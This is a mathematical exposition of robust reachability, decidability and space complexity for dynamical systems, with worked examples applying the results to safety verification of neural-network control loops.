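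Neither implication can be reversed. The halving map is set-robust from every state but not relation-robust. The quartic map f₀ is not set-robust from −1/4, but if the target is the states from 0.5 to 0.6, the answer "never reached" stays correct under errors of up to 0.0046 per step. The second implication also depends on the gap around the accepting zone, as the cart with the wall at 0 shows.

### Asking about balls instead of points

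If f can take irrational values, a machine cannot confirm that a trajectory hits a point exactly. Blanc and Bournez therefore replace the target point with a ball, the set of points within some distance of a centre. In their *ball problem*, a machine must decide whether the trajectory enters the open ball or never touches the closed ball, which includes the edge. The promise that one of these holds excludes "frontier reachability", where the trajectory touches the edge but never enters the interior. As before, a machine can confirm every "yes" by simulating the trajectory precisely enough.

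A grid search can still fail to confirm a "no". For example, the trajectory of the halving map from 1 never touches the closed ball with centre −¼ and radius ¼, which runs from −½ to 0, so the promise holds and the right answer is "no". But the trajectory converges to 0, which lies on the edge of the ball, so no grid search ever excludes the ball, just as none excludes the wall at 0. Blanc's version of the definition has the same difficulty, because it lets a perturbed trajectory end anywhere within ε of the target point, and a slightly larger error in the last step would then take the trajectory to the point itself.

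Blanc and Bournez avoid this case with an extra hypothesis. They prove that the ball problem is decidable if the perturbed and exact reachable sets agree and the reachable set from every rational point is closed.

This hypothesis is very restrictive because, in a compact space, a continuous map has a closed reachable set from x only if the trajectory eventually repeats a state. Suppose the reachable set is closed but the trajectory never repeats a state. Its states must accumulate somewhere, and because the set is closed, they accumulate only at states of the trajectory. By continuity, if they accumulate at one state, they also accumulate at all later ones. The accumulation points therefore form a compact set in which every point has others arbitrarily close to it. Such a set is uncountable, but a trajectory has only countably many states. So the theorem does not cover any loop that settles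 towards an equilibrium without reaching it.

A stronger promise is that either the trajectory enters the open ball or the closed ball misses the *closure* of the reachable set. On a compact space, set-robustness from x is then enough to decide which case holds. In the second case, the closed ball also misses the chain-reachable set, so a certificate excluding the ball exists and a machine will find it. The promise doesn't cover balls that the trajectory never enters but whose boundary contains one of its limit points. For the halving map, no machine can decide these cases from approximate data anyway.

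### True or ε-far from true

Blanc and Bournez call the claim "x reaches y" *ε-far from true* if some set S contains x but not y, and the system cannot leave S with errors below ε. Such a set is their proof that y is unreachable from x. For the halving map, the claim "1 reaches −½" is ¼-far from true. We can let S be all states above −½, since the map sends them to states above −¼.

The states that x reaches under errors below ε form the smallest set that contains x and that the system cannot leave under such errors. Hence the claim "x reaches y" is ε-far from true exactly if x does not reach y in the ε-perturbed system. A system is therefore relation-robust if and only if every such claim between rational points is either true or ε-far from true for some ε > 0. The halving map is not relation-robust, because the claim "1 reaches 0" is false but not ε-far from true for any ε > 0.

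The set used to prove a claim false need not contain x, since the trajectory can enter it later. Suppose f is continuous and the trajectory from x avoids y for finitely many steps, then enters a set that excludes y and that trajectories with errors below ε cannot leave. The trajectory stays some distance from y during those steps, so sufficiently small errors neither make it reach y nor keep it from entering the set. Blanc and Bournez prove that a continuous system is relation-robust exactly if, for every pair of points x and y, the trajectory from x either reaches y or enters such a set.

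Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals*, proved a result of the same form for logical formulas. Their formulas combine inequalities between computable functions with "for all" and "there exists", where each variable ranges over a bounded interval. No algorithm can determine the truth of all such formulas. The *δ-strengthening* of a formula adds a margin δ to every inequality, for example by changing t > 0 to t > δ. Given a formula and a rational δ > 0, their algorithm always halts and answers either "the formula is true" or "its δ-strengthening is false". If both are correct, it may give either answer. This guarantee is called *δ-decidability*. If strengthening does not change whether a formula is true, the algorithm determines its truth.

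For example, the formula "some x₀ between 0.8 and 0.9 satisfies x₀/8 − 0.11 > 0" states that a cart that halves its position at each step can still be beyond 0.11 after three steps. It is true by a margin of only 0.0025. With δ = 0.001, the algorithm must answer "true". With δ = 0.01, the strengthened formula is false, so both answers are allowed. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) applies this method to hybrid systems, but uses *δ-weakening*, which relaxes each inequality by δ instead of tightening it. For a formula stating that the system reaches an unsafe state, the possible answers are then "false" and "true after weakening".

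*Quantifiying the Robustness of Dynamical Systems* (Blanc and Bournez, 2024) presents the results on perturbed reachability and on δ-decidability within a single theory. But δ relaxes the inequalities of one fixed formula, whereas ε perturbs every step of a motion that may last forever. In the quartic example, the claim that the state exceeds 0.1 after k steps is false by a margin of more than 0.1 for every k, but the claim that it *ever* exceeds 0.1 becomes true under any error size. Each formula of Gao and colleagues can describe a fixed number of steps, and Blanc and Bournez point out that this logic is too weak to express their own results.

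### What set-robustness from every state implies

Collins's theorem gives no way to recognise a set-robust system. Fitzsimmons and Liu looked for a condition that engineers could check in practice, but report that they did not find one. Instead, they proved how restrictive set-robustness becomes when it must hold from every initial state.

Their theorem concerns *minimal invariant sets*. A set is invariant if the map sends it into itself. An invariant set is minimal if it is nonempty and closed and contains no smaller nonempty closed invariant set. Fixed points and periodic cycles are minimal. If a map rotates a circle by an irrational fraction of a full turn, the only minimal set is the whole circle. A minimal set is *stable* if trajectories stay as close to it as desired, provided they start close enough.

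Fitzsimmons and Liu prove that if the state space is compact and connected, f is continuous, and the system is set-robust from every state, then every minimal set is stable. They also prove that, under these assumptions, there is either exactly one minimal set, which attracts every trajectory, or infinitely many, each with others arbitrarily close to it.

*Nearby states have similar reachable sets.* A small error in the starting state has no more effect than a slightly larger error in the first step, and set-robustness limits the effect of small errors. So if y is close enough to x, all of C(y) lies close to C(x).

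*Every minimal set A is stable.* If a is in A, then C(a) is a closed invariant set inside A, so C(a) = A. States near a therefore reach only states near A.

*The states x for which C(x) contains A form a closed set W.* If C(x) meets A at some state a, then C(x) contains C(a), which is A. If C(x) does not meet A, then it lies a positive distance from A, and so does C(y) for every y close enough to x.

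*If no other minimal sets lie near A, then W is also open.* Trajectories that start close enough to A stay in a region that contains no other minimal set. The closure of each such trajectory contains a minimal set, which must be A, so W includes an open region around A. The trajectory from any state in W enters this region after finitely many steps, and by continuity, trajectories from nearby states enter it too.

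*Then A is the only minimal set.* In a connected space, a nonempty set that is both open and closed is the whole space, so every C(x) contains A. If B is a minimal set and b is in B, then C(b) = B contains A, so B = A by minimality.

Fitzsimmons and Liu use the identity map as an example of a system with infinitely many minimal sets. Every state is a stable fixed point under this map. On an interval, the identity is not set-robust, because small errors can carry the state step by step to any other state.

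For deterministic maps, this case never occurs. Suppose A and B are two different minimal sets. By set-robustness, the chain-reachable set from a state in A is A itself, so there is a certificate U around A that misses B. The states whose trajectories enter U form an open set that contains A but not B. Because the space is connected, some state x lies on the boundary of this open set. The exact trajectory from x never enters U, but an arbitrarily small error in the first step can put it on a trajectory that enters U and stays there. The system is therefore not set-robust from x.

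### Two loops that fail the condition

The map x² on the interval from 0 to 1 has fixed points at 0 and 1, and the one at 1 is unstable. A trajectory that starts at 0.999 falls to about 0.36 after ten steps and then quickly approaches 0. The reachable set from exactly 1 contains only 1, but the chain-reachable set is the whole interval.

The other loop has two stable equilibria. A cart moves between docks at −1 and 1, and each step doubles its position until it reaches a dock, where it stops. Two ReLU neurons can compute this map as −1 + max(2x + 1, 0) − max(2x − 1, 0). From 0.1 the cart moves through 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 to the dock at 1, and from −0.1 it goes to the other dock. From exactly 0 it never moves, but any error, however small, sends it to one dock or the other. Redesigning the controller cannot remove this problem, because any continuous loop on an interval with two stable equilibria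 has a state on the boundary between their basins of attraction.

A verifier works with one initial set and one unsafe set, and Collins's theorem requires set-robustness only for that initial set. Fitzsimmons and Liu conclude that engineers cannot rely on set-robustness for any system that might behave unstably, which is correct when set-robustness is required from every state.

| Loop | Initial states | Closure of the reachable set | Chain-reachable set | Set-robust |
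|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.9 | the trajectory and 0 | the same | yes |
| x² | 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 | no |
| x² | 0.9 to 1 | 0 to 1 | the same | yes |
| two docks | 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1 | the same | yes |
| two docks | 0 | 0 | −1 to 1 | no |
| two docks | −0.1 to 0.1 | −1 to 1 | the same | yes |
| quartic f₀ | −0.3 to −0.2 | −0.3 to 0 | −0.3 to 1/3 | no |

x² and the two-dock loop each fail to be set-robust from exactly one initial state. Widening the initial set to an interval around that state makes them set-robust, because neighbouring states then reach everything that errors could add. An engineer who knows the release position only approximately has to use such an interval anyway. The quartic map is a more serious case because its initial interval lies entirely on one side of the bottleneck at 0, and none of the states in it gets past without an error.

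The same cases also differ in whether their reachability relation can be plotted. Blanc and Bournez prove that a machine given a name of f can draw all pairs (x, y) for which x reaches y, to any desired resolution, only if small errors add no pairs outside the closure of the relation. For x² and the two docks, errors add pairs such as (1, ½) and (0, 1), but these are limits of exact pairs with slightly different starting states, so the drawing is computable. For f₀, errors add the pair (−¼, ¼), which has no exact pairs near it, so the drawing is not computable.

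A single safety question requires still less. The two-dock cart released at 0.1 avoids the left dock under any errors below 0.1, regardless of what happens at 0. The chain-reachable set may be larger than the reachable set if the extra states are safe, as with the certificate that keeps f₀ below 0.34.

### Conditions that guarantee robustness

If f has a Lipschitz constant L < 1, it is set-robust from every state, because errors below δ move the state at most δ + Lδ + L²δ + … = δ/(1 − L) away from the exact trajectory, and this bound goes to zero with δ. Fitzsimmons and Liu suggest starting the search for sufficient conditions with maps for which L ≤ 1. This condition guarantees that all minimal sets are stable, but it is not sufficient for set-robustness, since the identity has L = 1 and is not set-robust.

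For deterministic maps on a compact space, we can replace L < 1 with a much weaker condition, that a single stable minimal set attracts every trajectory. Such a set has certificates arbitrarily close to it, and each exact trajectory enters each certificate after finitely many steps. Sufficiently small errors do not prevent this and cannot carry the state out again. On a connected space the condition is also necessary, by the theorem of Fitzsimmons and Liu and the argument above about two minimal sets. An engineer who proves that a loop settles to one equilibrium from every starting state has therefore also proved that it is set-robust.

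Other work concerns particular targets or instances. *The Pseudo-Reachability Problem for Diagonalisable Linear Dynamical Systems* (2022) considers maps x ↦ Mx with a diagonalisable matrix M and a target set S. It calls S robustly reachable if, for every ε > 0, some state within ε of the initial state leads into S. In one case of the proof, S is always robustly reachable, and in the other it is enough to check a finite number of steps. The perturbed question is therefore decidable for these systems, so the verifier needs no promise of robustness. Neumann (2025), in *Deciding Robust Instances of an Escape Problem for Dynamical Systems*, likewise studies robust instances rather than robust systems.

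### Is undecidability an artefact of the model?

Blanc and Bournez argue that undecidability implies sensitivity to infinitesimal errors, a sensitivity that engineers do not usually expect of real systems. They therefore regard undecidability, "somehow informally", as an artefact of a theory that always assumes exactness. Fitzsimmons and Liu describe a similar belief, which they call folklore, that reachable sets are non-computable only for artificial systems that would never arise in practice.

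The first step of the argument is a theorem for computable Lipschitz systems in a bounded region. The claim that sensitive systems are artificial is much weaker, because a loop with two docks is an ordinary design and has a sensitive state. Simulations of Turing machines are unusual in how their sensitive instances are distributed. In the two-dock loop, we can identify the one sensitive state and avoid it, for example by never releasing the cart within 0.05 of the middle, so that errors below 0.05 never carry it across the middle. In a bounded simulation of a universal machine, no algorithm can identify all the sensitive inputs, because we could then decide the halting problem by answering "no" on those inputs and running the usual two searches on the others.

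The argument fails at the first step in an unbounded space, as the ReLU network with the staircase function showed. Graça and Zhong use a similar correction of errors to prove that some basins of attraction are non-computable. They start from a map on three-dimensional space in which points with whole-number coordinates encode the configurations of a universal Turing machine, and the halting configuration is a stable fixed point. Near each of these points, the map shrinks distances at least fourfold, which removes small errors before they can build up. The ball of radius 1/8 around a configuration's point lies entirely inside the basin of attraction if the machine halts from that configuration, and entirely outside otherwise. Computing even a coarse approximation of the basin would therefore solve the halting problem, and the same is true for every map whose values and slopes are close enough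 to those of the original. For differential equations on a closed disc in the plane, Graça and Zhong also prove that a machine can compute the basins of all stable equilibria if the system is *structurally stable*, meaning that small changes only deform its pattern of trajectories. Such systems may have several stable equilibria with unstable ones between them, so they need not be set-robust from every state. They are also typical, since an arbitrarily small change can make any smooth system on the disc structurally stable.

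For bounded systems, the artefact claim is right if the question includes a fixed tolerance, since the grid automaton then always gives an answer.

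## How much precision and memory a robust answer costs

For a language-robust or relation-robust system, an algorithm that tries finer and finer grids eventually answers every reachability question. But this guarantee doesn't limit how fine the grid must become, so computing the answer may take more memory than any computer has. Blanc and Bournez obtained limits by also measuring how large an error can be without changing each answer.

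### Answers that survive errors of a known size

Complexity theorists measure how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the length n of its input. PTIME is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in at most p(n) steps, where p is a polynomial. PSPACE is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm solves with at most p(n) cells of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains PTIME, because an algorithm cannot use many more cells than it takes steps. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is larger, because p(n) cells can hold exponentially many different contents and an algorithm may have to go through all of them.

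In the reachability problem, the system is fixed and the input is a starting point x and a target point y, both with rational coordinates. Let n be the number of bits needed to write them down. The system is *polynomially robust* if there is a polynomial p such that errors below 2^(−p(n)) never change whether x reaches y. Blanc and Bournez prove that reachability for such a system is in PSPACE if the state space is a box with rational corners and the map is Lipschitz and computable in polynomial time.

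Newton's method for √2, the map g(x) = x/2 + 1/x on the interval from 1 to 2, is polynomially robust. Since g at least halves distances, errors below ε keep the state within 2ε of the exact trajectory, so we only need to bound how close that trajectory can come to a rational target it never hits. A target with denominator q is more than 1/(4q²) away from √2. The trajectory converges so fast that after roughly log₂ n steps it stays much closer to √2 than that. Its earlier points are fractions with on the order of n² digits, so each differs from the target by at least 2^(−Cn²) for some constant C. A margin of this form therefore works for every target.

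### One grid settles the question

Let ε = 2^(−p(n)) be the margin and L the Lipschitz constant. The proof uses the same kind of grid automaton as the theorem on language-robust systems, but it needs only one grid, with cells of width

δ < ε/(2L + 4).

We can picture the automaton as a graph with an arrow from each cell to every cell it may move to. As before, every trajectory with errors up to δ follows a path of arrows, and every path gives a trajectory with somewhat larger errors. Here those errors are below (2L + 4)δ and therefore below ε.

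If no path leads from the cell of x to the cell of y, then x does not reach y. If there is a path, x reaches y with errors below ε. Since errors of this size do not change the answer, x also reaches y without errors.

The constant is 2L + 4 instead of the earlier L + 4 because the algorithm may now evaluate f anywhere in a cell, not only at its centre. Blanc and Bournez use balls of radius δ instead of cells of width δ. Two points of such a ball can be almost 2δ apart, so the constant should be 2L + 5, but this doesn't affect the theorem.

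### Searching a graph without storing it

The number of cells is exponential in the number of digits of δ, so an algorithm with polynomial memory cannot store the graph. Blanc and Bournez instead recompute its arrows as needed, using a method from the proof of Savitch's theorem.

To decide whether a path of at most 2ᵏ steps leads from cell A to cell B, the algorithm tries every cell C as a possible midpoint. For each C, it checks whether a path of at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps leads from A to C and then, reusing the same memory, whether one leads from C to B. It does both checks the same way, trying new midpoints for each, until only single steps remain. It checks a single step by computing f at one point.

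At any moment the algorithm stores only one midpoint for each level of this recursion. If the grid has 2ˢ cells, each cell's address takes s bits. A shortest path never visits a cell twice, so s levels are enough, and the midpoints take s² bits in total. Since s is proportional to the number of digits of δ, this total is polynomial in n.

### A loop with four state variables

Suppose a loop's state has four coordinates between −1 and 1, with Lipschitz constant L = 2 and a margin of 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. Then 2L + 4 = 8, so δ must be below 2⁻¹⁰/8 = 2⁻¹³, and we choose δ = 2⁻¹⁴. Each axis has 2/2⁻¹⁴ = 2¹⁵ = 32,768 cells, and the whole grid has 2⁶⁰, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. A cell's address takes 15 bits per coordinate, or 60 bits in total, which is less than eight bytes.

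An ordinary search marks the cells it has reached, which at one bit per grid cell takes 2⁶⁰ bits, or 144 petabytes. Savitch's method stores 60 midpoints of 60 bits each, one bit per level to record which half of the path it is checking, and the addresses of the first and last cells. That is 3,780 bits, or less than 500 bytes, plus the working memory for computing f.

Savitch's method saves memory but can take far more time. At each of the 60 levels, it may try 2⁶⁰ midpoints with two questions each, so in the worst case it checks 2³⁶⁶⁰, or about 10¹¹⁰², single steps. An ordinary search that processes a billion cells per second would cover the whole grid in about 37 years. So the theorem classifies the problem but does not provide a practical program. A practical program would store only the cells it reaches, which may be few if the loop quickly settles near an equilibrium.

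| Loop | Bits per cell address | One bit for every cell | Savitch's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| the example | 60 | 144 petabytes | 473 bytes |
| margin 2⁻⁵ instead of 2⁻¹⁰ | 40 | 137 gigabytes | 215 bytes |
| margin 2⁻²⁰ | 100 | 1.6 × 10²⁹ bytes | 1,288 bytes |
| two state variables instead of four | 30 | 134 megabytes | 124 bytes |
| eight state variables | 120 | 1.7 × 10³⁵ bytes | 1,845 bytes |
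| Lipschitz constant 1,000 instead of 2 | 88 | 3.9 × 10²⁵ bytes | 1,001 bytes |

Halving the margin adds one bit per coordinate, which multiplies the number of cells by 16 when there are four state variables. Doubling the number of state variables doubles the length of an address and so squares the number of cells. The Lipschitz constant L matters less, because doubling it adds at most about one bit per coordinate. But L can grow exponentially with the depth of a neural network, because each layer can multiply it. Ten layers that each stretch distances by a factor of 4 can give L ≈ 10⁶, which adds 18 bits per coordinate to the example.

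### Why long runs need no extra digits

The precision and memory required do not depend on the number of steps, although a trajectory may take exponentially many steps to reach its target. If we tried to follow the exact trajectory instead, an error could double at every step when L = 2, so a million steps could require a million additional bits. Blanc and Bournez, in *The Complexity of Computing in Continuous Time* (2024), note that the precision needed for such long runs may be exponential in the input size. The grid search in the example uses 15 bits per coordinate for any number of steps, because the promised margin allows it to round after every step.

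A simpler method simulates the loop once, rounding each state to the grid, and needs hardly any memory. If the rounded run reaches the target, the answer is "yes", because the run is a trajectory with errors below the margin. If it does not, the exact trajectory may still reach the target, because rounding can move the run away from the exact trajectory. The grid search avoids this problem by covering all permitted errors at once.

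Blanc and Bournez also relate precision to memory, using the noisy Turing machines of Asarin and Bouajjani, in which noise may rewrite the tape beyond a certain distance from the head. They prove that a language is in PSPACE exactly if, for some polynomial p, some machine recognises it and noise more than p(n) cells from the head never changes the machine's answers on inputs of length n. A machine that uses only q(n) cells is unaffected by noise further away than that, because it never reads those cells. Conversely, if distant cells don't matter, an algorithm only has to search the possible contents of the nearby ones, again with Savitch's method.

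When a real number encodes the tape, cells far from the head correspond to late digits, so noise in those cells causes only a small error in the number. Blanc and Bournez use this to translate every problem in PSPACE into a reachability question about a polynomially robust piecewise affine map. Reachability for polynomially robust systems is therefore, in general, at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. However, their definition allows these maps to be discontinuous, while their algorithm requires a Lipschitz map, so it remains open whether Lipschitz systems are easier.

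### Smooth systems are just as hard

Blanc settled this in 2026 by proving that the problem is *PSPACE-complete* for smooth Lipschitz maps, which means that it is in PSPACE and that every other problem in PSPACE translates into it in polynomial time. The maps in the proof use only constants, addition, subtraction, division by 2 and 3, and the function tanh, so they amount to neural networks with tanh neurons. The input includes the map, the starting point, a target box and the number p of bits in the margin 2⁻ᵖ, written in *unary* as a row of p marks. The memory can therefore grow polynomially with p, rather than with the roughly log₂ p digits that p would take in binary.

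The proof simulates a machine with S tape cells, using the base-4 code with digits 1 and 3. When the head moves right, the error in the number for the right half of the tape grows by a factor of 4, and the error in the number for the left half shrinks by the same factor. A move to the left does the opposite. Since the head is never more than S cells away from any earlier position, no error grows by more than a factor of 4^S in total. After t steps, the accumulated error is therefore at most (t + 1) · 4^S times the error of a single step.

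If a machine with S cells halts, it does so within exponentially many steps, since otherwise it would repeat a configuration. The codes of different configurations are at least 4^(−(S+1)) apart. Blanc shows that a precision of 9S bits plus a constant keeps the simulation correct. About 5S of these bits allow for the number of steps, 2S for the growth of errors and 2S for the distance between codes. The permitted error shrinks to zero as S grows, so a machine with unlimited tape has no fixed error margin, and the simulation does not make reachability undecidable for robust systems.

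Blanc also proves a version of the theorem for maps that an algorithm accesses partly through approximations. In this version, reachability for polynomially robust Lipschitz systems is complete for *second-order polynomial space*. The algorithm gets information about the map by querying an oracle. Since the length of the answer depends on the query, the size of the input is a function ℓ, where ℓ(n) is the length of the answer to a query of length n. A second-order polynomial may apply ℓ as well as add and multiply, as in ℓ(n² + ℓ(n)) + 3n, and second-order polynomial space is memory bounded by such an expression. Type-two machines are less suitable for measuring resource use here because they read a name in a fixed order and may have to pass exponentially many entries before reaching the one they need.

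### Limits on time and length

Blanc and Bournez obtain PTIME instead of PSPACE when they bound computation time. Their noisy Turing machine works correctly for the first p(n) steps, where p is a polynomial, and then its internal state may change arbitrarily. If these changes never affect the machine's answers, an algorithm can simulate p(n) steps and answer "no" if the machine has not accepted by then. Conversely, a machine that always halts within p(n) steps finishes before the noise begins.

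They also consider the *length* of a trajectory, the sum of the distances between successive states. Reachability is in PTIME if every reachable target lies on a trajectory of polynomial length and every step has length between 1/q(n) and q(n), where q is a polynomial and n is the size of the current state. The lower bound is needed because a bound on total length does not by itself limit the number of steps. Starting from 0.9, the cart takes infinitely many steps, of lengths 0.45, 0.225, 0.1125 and so on, with a total length of only 0.9.

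In continuous time, the length of the solution curve is a better measure of computation than time. The equations ẋ = −x and ẋ = −1000x trace the same curve, but the second does so a thousand times faster. Measured by time alone, the second would seem to require less computation, although it produces the same states. Olivier Bournez, Daniel Graça and Amaury Pouly proved that PTIME corresponds to differential equations with polynomial right-hand sides whose solution curves have polynomial length.

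### Precision for differential equations

Blanc and Bournez give a corresponding description of polynomial space in *The Complexity of Computing in Continuous Time*. They report a theorem by Akitoshi Kawamura that computing the solution of a Lipschitz differential equation can be PSPACE-complete even over one unit of time and with a velocity computable in polynomial time. Over longer times, the number of digits that standard methods need can grow in proportion to the time, as it can in discrete time.

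Their alternative applies Savitch's idea to the flow. To reach its state at time T, the system runs for T/2 from its state at time T/2. The algorithm therefore tries possible states for the halfway point, rounded to a suitable precision, and splits each half in the same way until the remaining time is short enough for an ordinary numerical method.

This works if the equation is numerically stable, meaning that working with p(n) digits throughout, for some polynomial p, gives n correct digits of the solution. Blanc and Bournez prove that the solution of such an equation is computable in polynomial space if the starting value and the velocity are. They also prove the converse, that suitable stable equations can simulate every polynomial-space computation. Blanc (2025), in *Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Systems over the Reals*, describes the result as a way to measure the memory of a physical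 system. The user still has to show that the equation is stable, which may be as difficult as finding a margin in discrete time.

Blanc's 2026 paper extends the completeness theorem to continuous time, again for polynomially robust Lipschitz systems and second-order polynomial space. The proof turns a discrete map into a differential equation with two copies of the state. During the first half of each time unit, one copy moves towards the next state while the other stays almost still and stores the old one. During the second half, the second copy moves to match the first. Each copy moves towards a rounded value, which removes earlier errors before they add up. Unlike Kawamura's theorem, the result concerns reachability without a given time limit.

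### The margin is not known in advance

To run the search on a single grid, a verifier needs the polynomial p. Without p, it can try δ = 2⁻¹, 2⁻², 2⁻³ and so on, as Blanc and Bournez do to find proofs of unreachability. If a grid has no path to the target, the loop can't reach it. But a path on the grid doesn't prove that the loop reaches the target unless the margin is known, because a finer grid may have no path.

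The coarse grids add little computation. With four state variables, halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by 16, so all the earlier grids together have only about a fifteenth as many cells as the last one. The difficulty is deciding when to give up refining the grid.

The quartic map shows this with a single state variable. For any small c > 0, the loop f₀ − c with initial state −1/4 avoids the target, the states from 0.1 to 0.3, under errors below c. Slightly larger errors can move it into the target. We can take L = 2 between −1/3 and 1/3. The grid cannot exclude the target while δ is larger than c, and always excludes it once δ < c/8. If c = 2⁻⁵⁰, the first forty halvings all fail, as they do if c = 0, where no grid ever succeeds. A verifier who has only approximations to c cannot tell from these failures whether to continue.

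A fixed tolerance avoids this problem because it determines the grid in advance, but the available memory limits how small the tolerance can be. For instance, a program with 137 gigabytes of memory can mark 2⁴⁰ cells, which gives ten bits per coordinate for a loop with four state variables. With L = 2, the program is certain to exclude an unreachable target only if the loop avoids that target under errors larger than 2⁻⁶, or about 0.016.

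## Which questions about a neural control loop approximate data can answer

The theorems about robust systems assume a computable Lipschitz map on a bounded region. A neural controller and an ordinary plant together form such a map, so the theorems determine what a verifier can learn about the loop from approximate data. But the computer stores the network's weights exactly, and exact data can settle more questions than approximate data.

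### The closed loop as a computable Lipschitz map

Let the plant P be computable with Lipschitz constant L_P, and let the network N have Lipschitz constant L_N. If we measure distances by the largest difference in any coordinate, the closed loop f(x) = P(x, N(x)) satisfies

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L_P · max(‖x − y‖, ‖N(x) − N(y)‖) ≤ L_P · max(1, L_N) · ‖x − y‖.

So f is Lipschitz. The slope of tanh is never above 1, so only the weights can stretch distances. The function f is also computable. Stored weights are rational, so a machine can evaluate a ReLU network exactly at any rational state. The output of a tanh neuron is usually irrational, but a machine can compute tanh to any accuracy.

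Multiplying the bounds for each layer gives a valid L_N, but often one much larger than necessary. Zhou and colleagues point out that finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, and that even approximating it is hard. Their algorithm encloses the constant using interval arithmetic. They prove that the enclosures converge for differentiable networks, and for ReLU networks whose switching surfaces do not meet in special ways, but the method doesn't scale to large networks. They consider an underestimate more serious than an overestimate, because it makes a sensitive network look safe. In a grid search, an overestimate only makes the grid finer than necessary.

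The theorems also require f to map a bounded region into itself, which a real loop may not do. For safety questions, we can enforce this by choosing a box with the safe set in its interior and replacing any state that falls outside the box with the nearest point in the box. This never increases the distance between two states, and it changes a trajectory only after it has left the safe set.

If the plant moves continuously and the controller updates its output at fixed times, f is the flow over one control period. (A controller that picks the action with the highest score needs the set-valued version of the loop.)

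### A constructed loop that fails after fifty steps

The following example is constructed to separate the effects of exact weights, measured parameters and a limited number of steps. The state x lies between −1 and 1, and the next state is

x⁺ = min(1, x + u), with u = ε + ½·ReLU(x) + ½·ReLU(−x).

The network outputs ε + |x|/2, so the next state is x/2 + ε if x ≤ 0 and min(1, 3x/2 + ε) if x ≥ 0. The loop starts at −1, and all states above ½ are unsafe.

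If ε = 0, the state moves through −1, −½, −¼ and so on, and never reaches 0. Now let ε = 2⁻²⁰, or about one millionth. While the state is negative, xₖ = 2ε − (1 + 2ε)/2ᵏ. The state is still just below 0 at step 19 and reaches about ε at step 20. From there, its distance from −2ε grows by half at every step. The state is about 0.37 at step 49 and 0.55 at step 50, so the loop becomes unsafe at step 50.

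| ε | State after 40 steps | First unsafe step |
|---|---|---|
| −2⁻²⁰ | about −0.000002 | none |
| 0 | −2⁻⁴⁰ | none |
| 2⁻³⁰ | about 0.00000016 | 77 |
| 2⁻²⁰ | about 0.0095 | 50 |
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 23 |

A 40-step check detects no failure at ε = 2⁻²⁰. Halving ε delays the failure by about 2.7 steps on average, so a check of any fixed length misses the failure for some positive ε.

Suppose the verifier is given only that ε lies between −2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻²⁰. A larger ε never lowers the state, so ε = 2⁻²⁰ is the worst case. The verifier can prove safety for 49 steps but not for 50. More accurate data extend the proof by about 2.7 steps per bit, but no finite accuracy extends it to all time. At ε = 0, the chain-reachable set contains the whole interval from 0 to 1, and so does every certificate.

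If the weights are exact and the stored bias is 0, then for every x from −1 to 0 the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so the next state is x/2. The interval [−1, 0] therefore maps into itself. It contains the initial state and no unsafe state, so the loop is safe for all time.

This proof also relies on the plant's exact formula, x + u. Suppose the real plant adds a drift d at every step, and engineers have measured d as 0 with an error of up to 2⁻²⁰. The loop then depends on ε + d, so knowing ε exactly does not help, but changing the design to use a bias of −2⁻¹⁰ does. The states below 0 then form a certificate for every possible d, because the next state from 0 is ε + d, which is negative. With this bias, the cart comes to rest at about −0.002 instead of 0.

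### Reaching a target and staying safe

Approximate data can confirm that some trajectory enters an open target and, if the initial set is compact, that *every* initial state leads there. Each initial state reaches the target after some number of steps, and so do all sufficiently close states. Finitely many such neighbourhoods cover the initial set, so one limit on the number of steps works for all of them, and a machine can find it by trying successively larger limits. A refutation requires a certificate that excludes the target, and no such certificate exists for the constructed loop at ε = 0 when the target is the set of states above ½.

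Approximate data almost always suffice to decide whether the loop stays safe for a fixed number of steps T, because a machine can compute the first T steps to any accuracy. They are insufficient only when the trajectory touches the edge of the unsafe region without entering it. For the constructed loop at ε = 0, a machine can prove safety for any given T, but it must read more of the name as T grows.

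Collins points out that, with approximate data, the best method for deciding whether a loop stays safe for all time is to run two searches in parallel, one for a certificate of safety and one for a reachable unsafe state. If the loop is safe only when there are no errors, neither search ever finishes.

### Convergence, tangency and robustness

Engineers often want a proof that the loop settles at a given point p, such as a dock. This requires p to be an equilibrium, which means f(p) must equal p exactly. Approximate data cannot confirm this equality, because a loop with a slightly shifted equilibrium fits the same data. They can be used to refute convergence to p, either by showing that f(p) differs from p or by finding a certificate that the state stays trapped away from p. Sometimes the equality follows from the form of the model. In the constructed loop, for example, the term min(1, …)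 acts as a mechanical stop, and the state provably comes to rest at 1 if ε is positive.

It is easier to confirm the weaker statement that the loop eventually stays within a small ball around p. A certificate inside that ball, together with a proof that the trajectory enters it, is enough. If the verifier also knows that f has a Lipschitz constant below 1 there, it can conclude that all trajectories inside converge to a single equilibrium, though the data determine its position only approximately. A Lipschitz bound can be computed from the weights and the plant, but not from a list of which boxes map into which.

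Exact tangency means that a trajectory touches the edge of the unsafe region but does not enter its interior. Approximate data can never confirm exact tangency, but over a fixed number of steps they can refute it whenever it is false, since the trajectory then either enters the interior or stays some distance away from the unsafe region.

Determining whether a loop is set-robust is even harder. The docking cart with f(x) = x/2 is set-robust. If friction instead holds the cart still within a micrometre of the dock, and each step from slightly further out takes it to the edge of this zone, the loop is not set-robust, because small errors can move the cart anywhere within the zone. Both loops fit the same data if the data are accurate only to a few micrometres, so such data cannot confirm set-robustness. More accurate data fail in the same way for a smaller zone. Approximate data cannot always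 refute set-robustness either, because the constructed loop is not set-robust at ε = 0 but is for every small nonzero ε. A machine can only confirm that the lower and outer approximations differ by less than a chosen distance.

| Question | Data can confirm it | Data can refute it | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does some trajectory enter an open target? | whenever true | if a certificate excludes the target | arbitrarily small errors lead to the target or its edge, but the exact loop does not enter |
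| Is the loop safe for T steps? | if it stays clear of the unsafe region | if it enters the interior | it only touches the edge |
| Is it safe for all time? | if it is robustly safe | if it enters the interior | it is safe only without errors, or only touches the edge |
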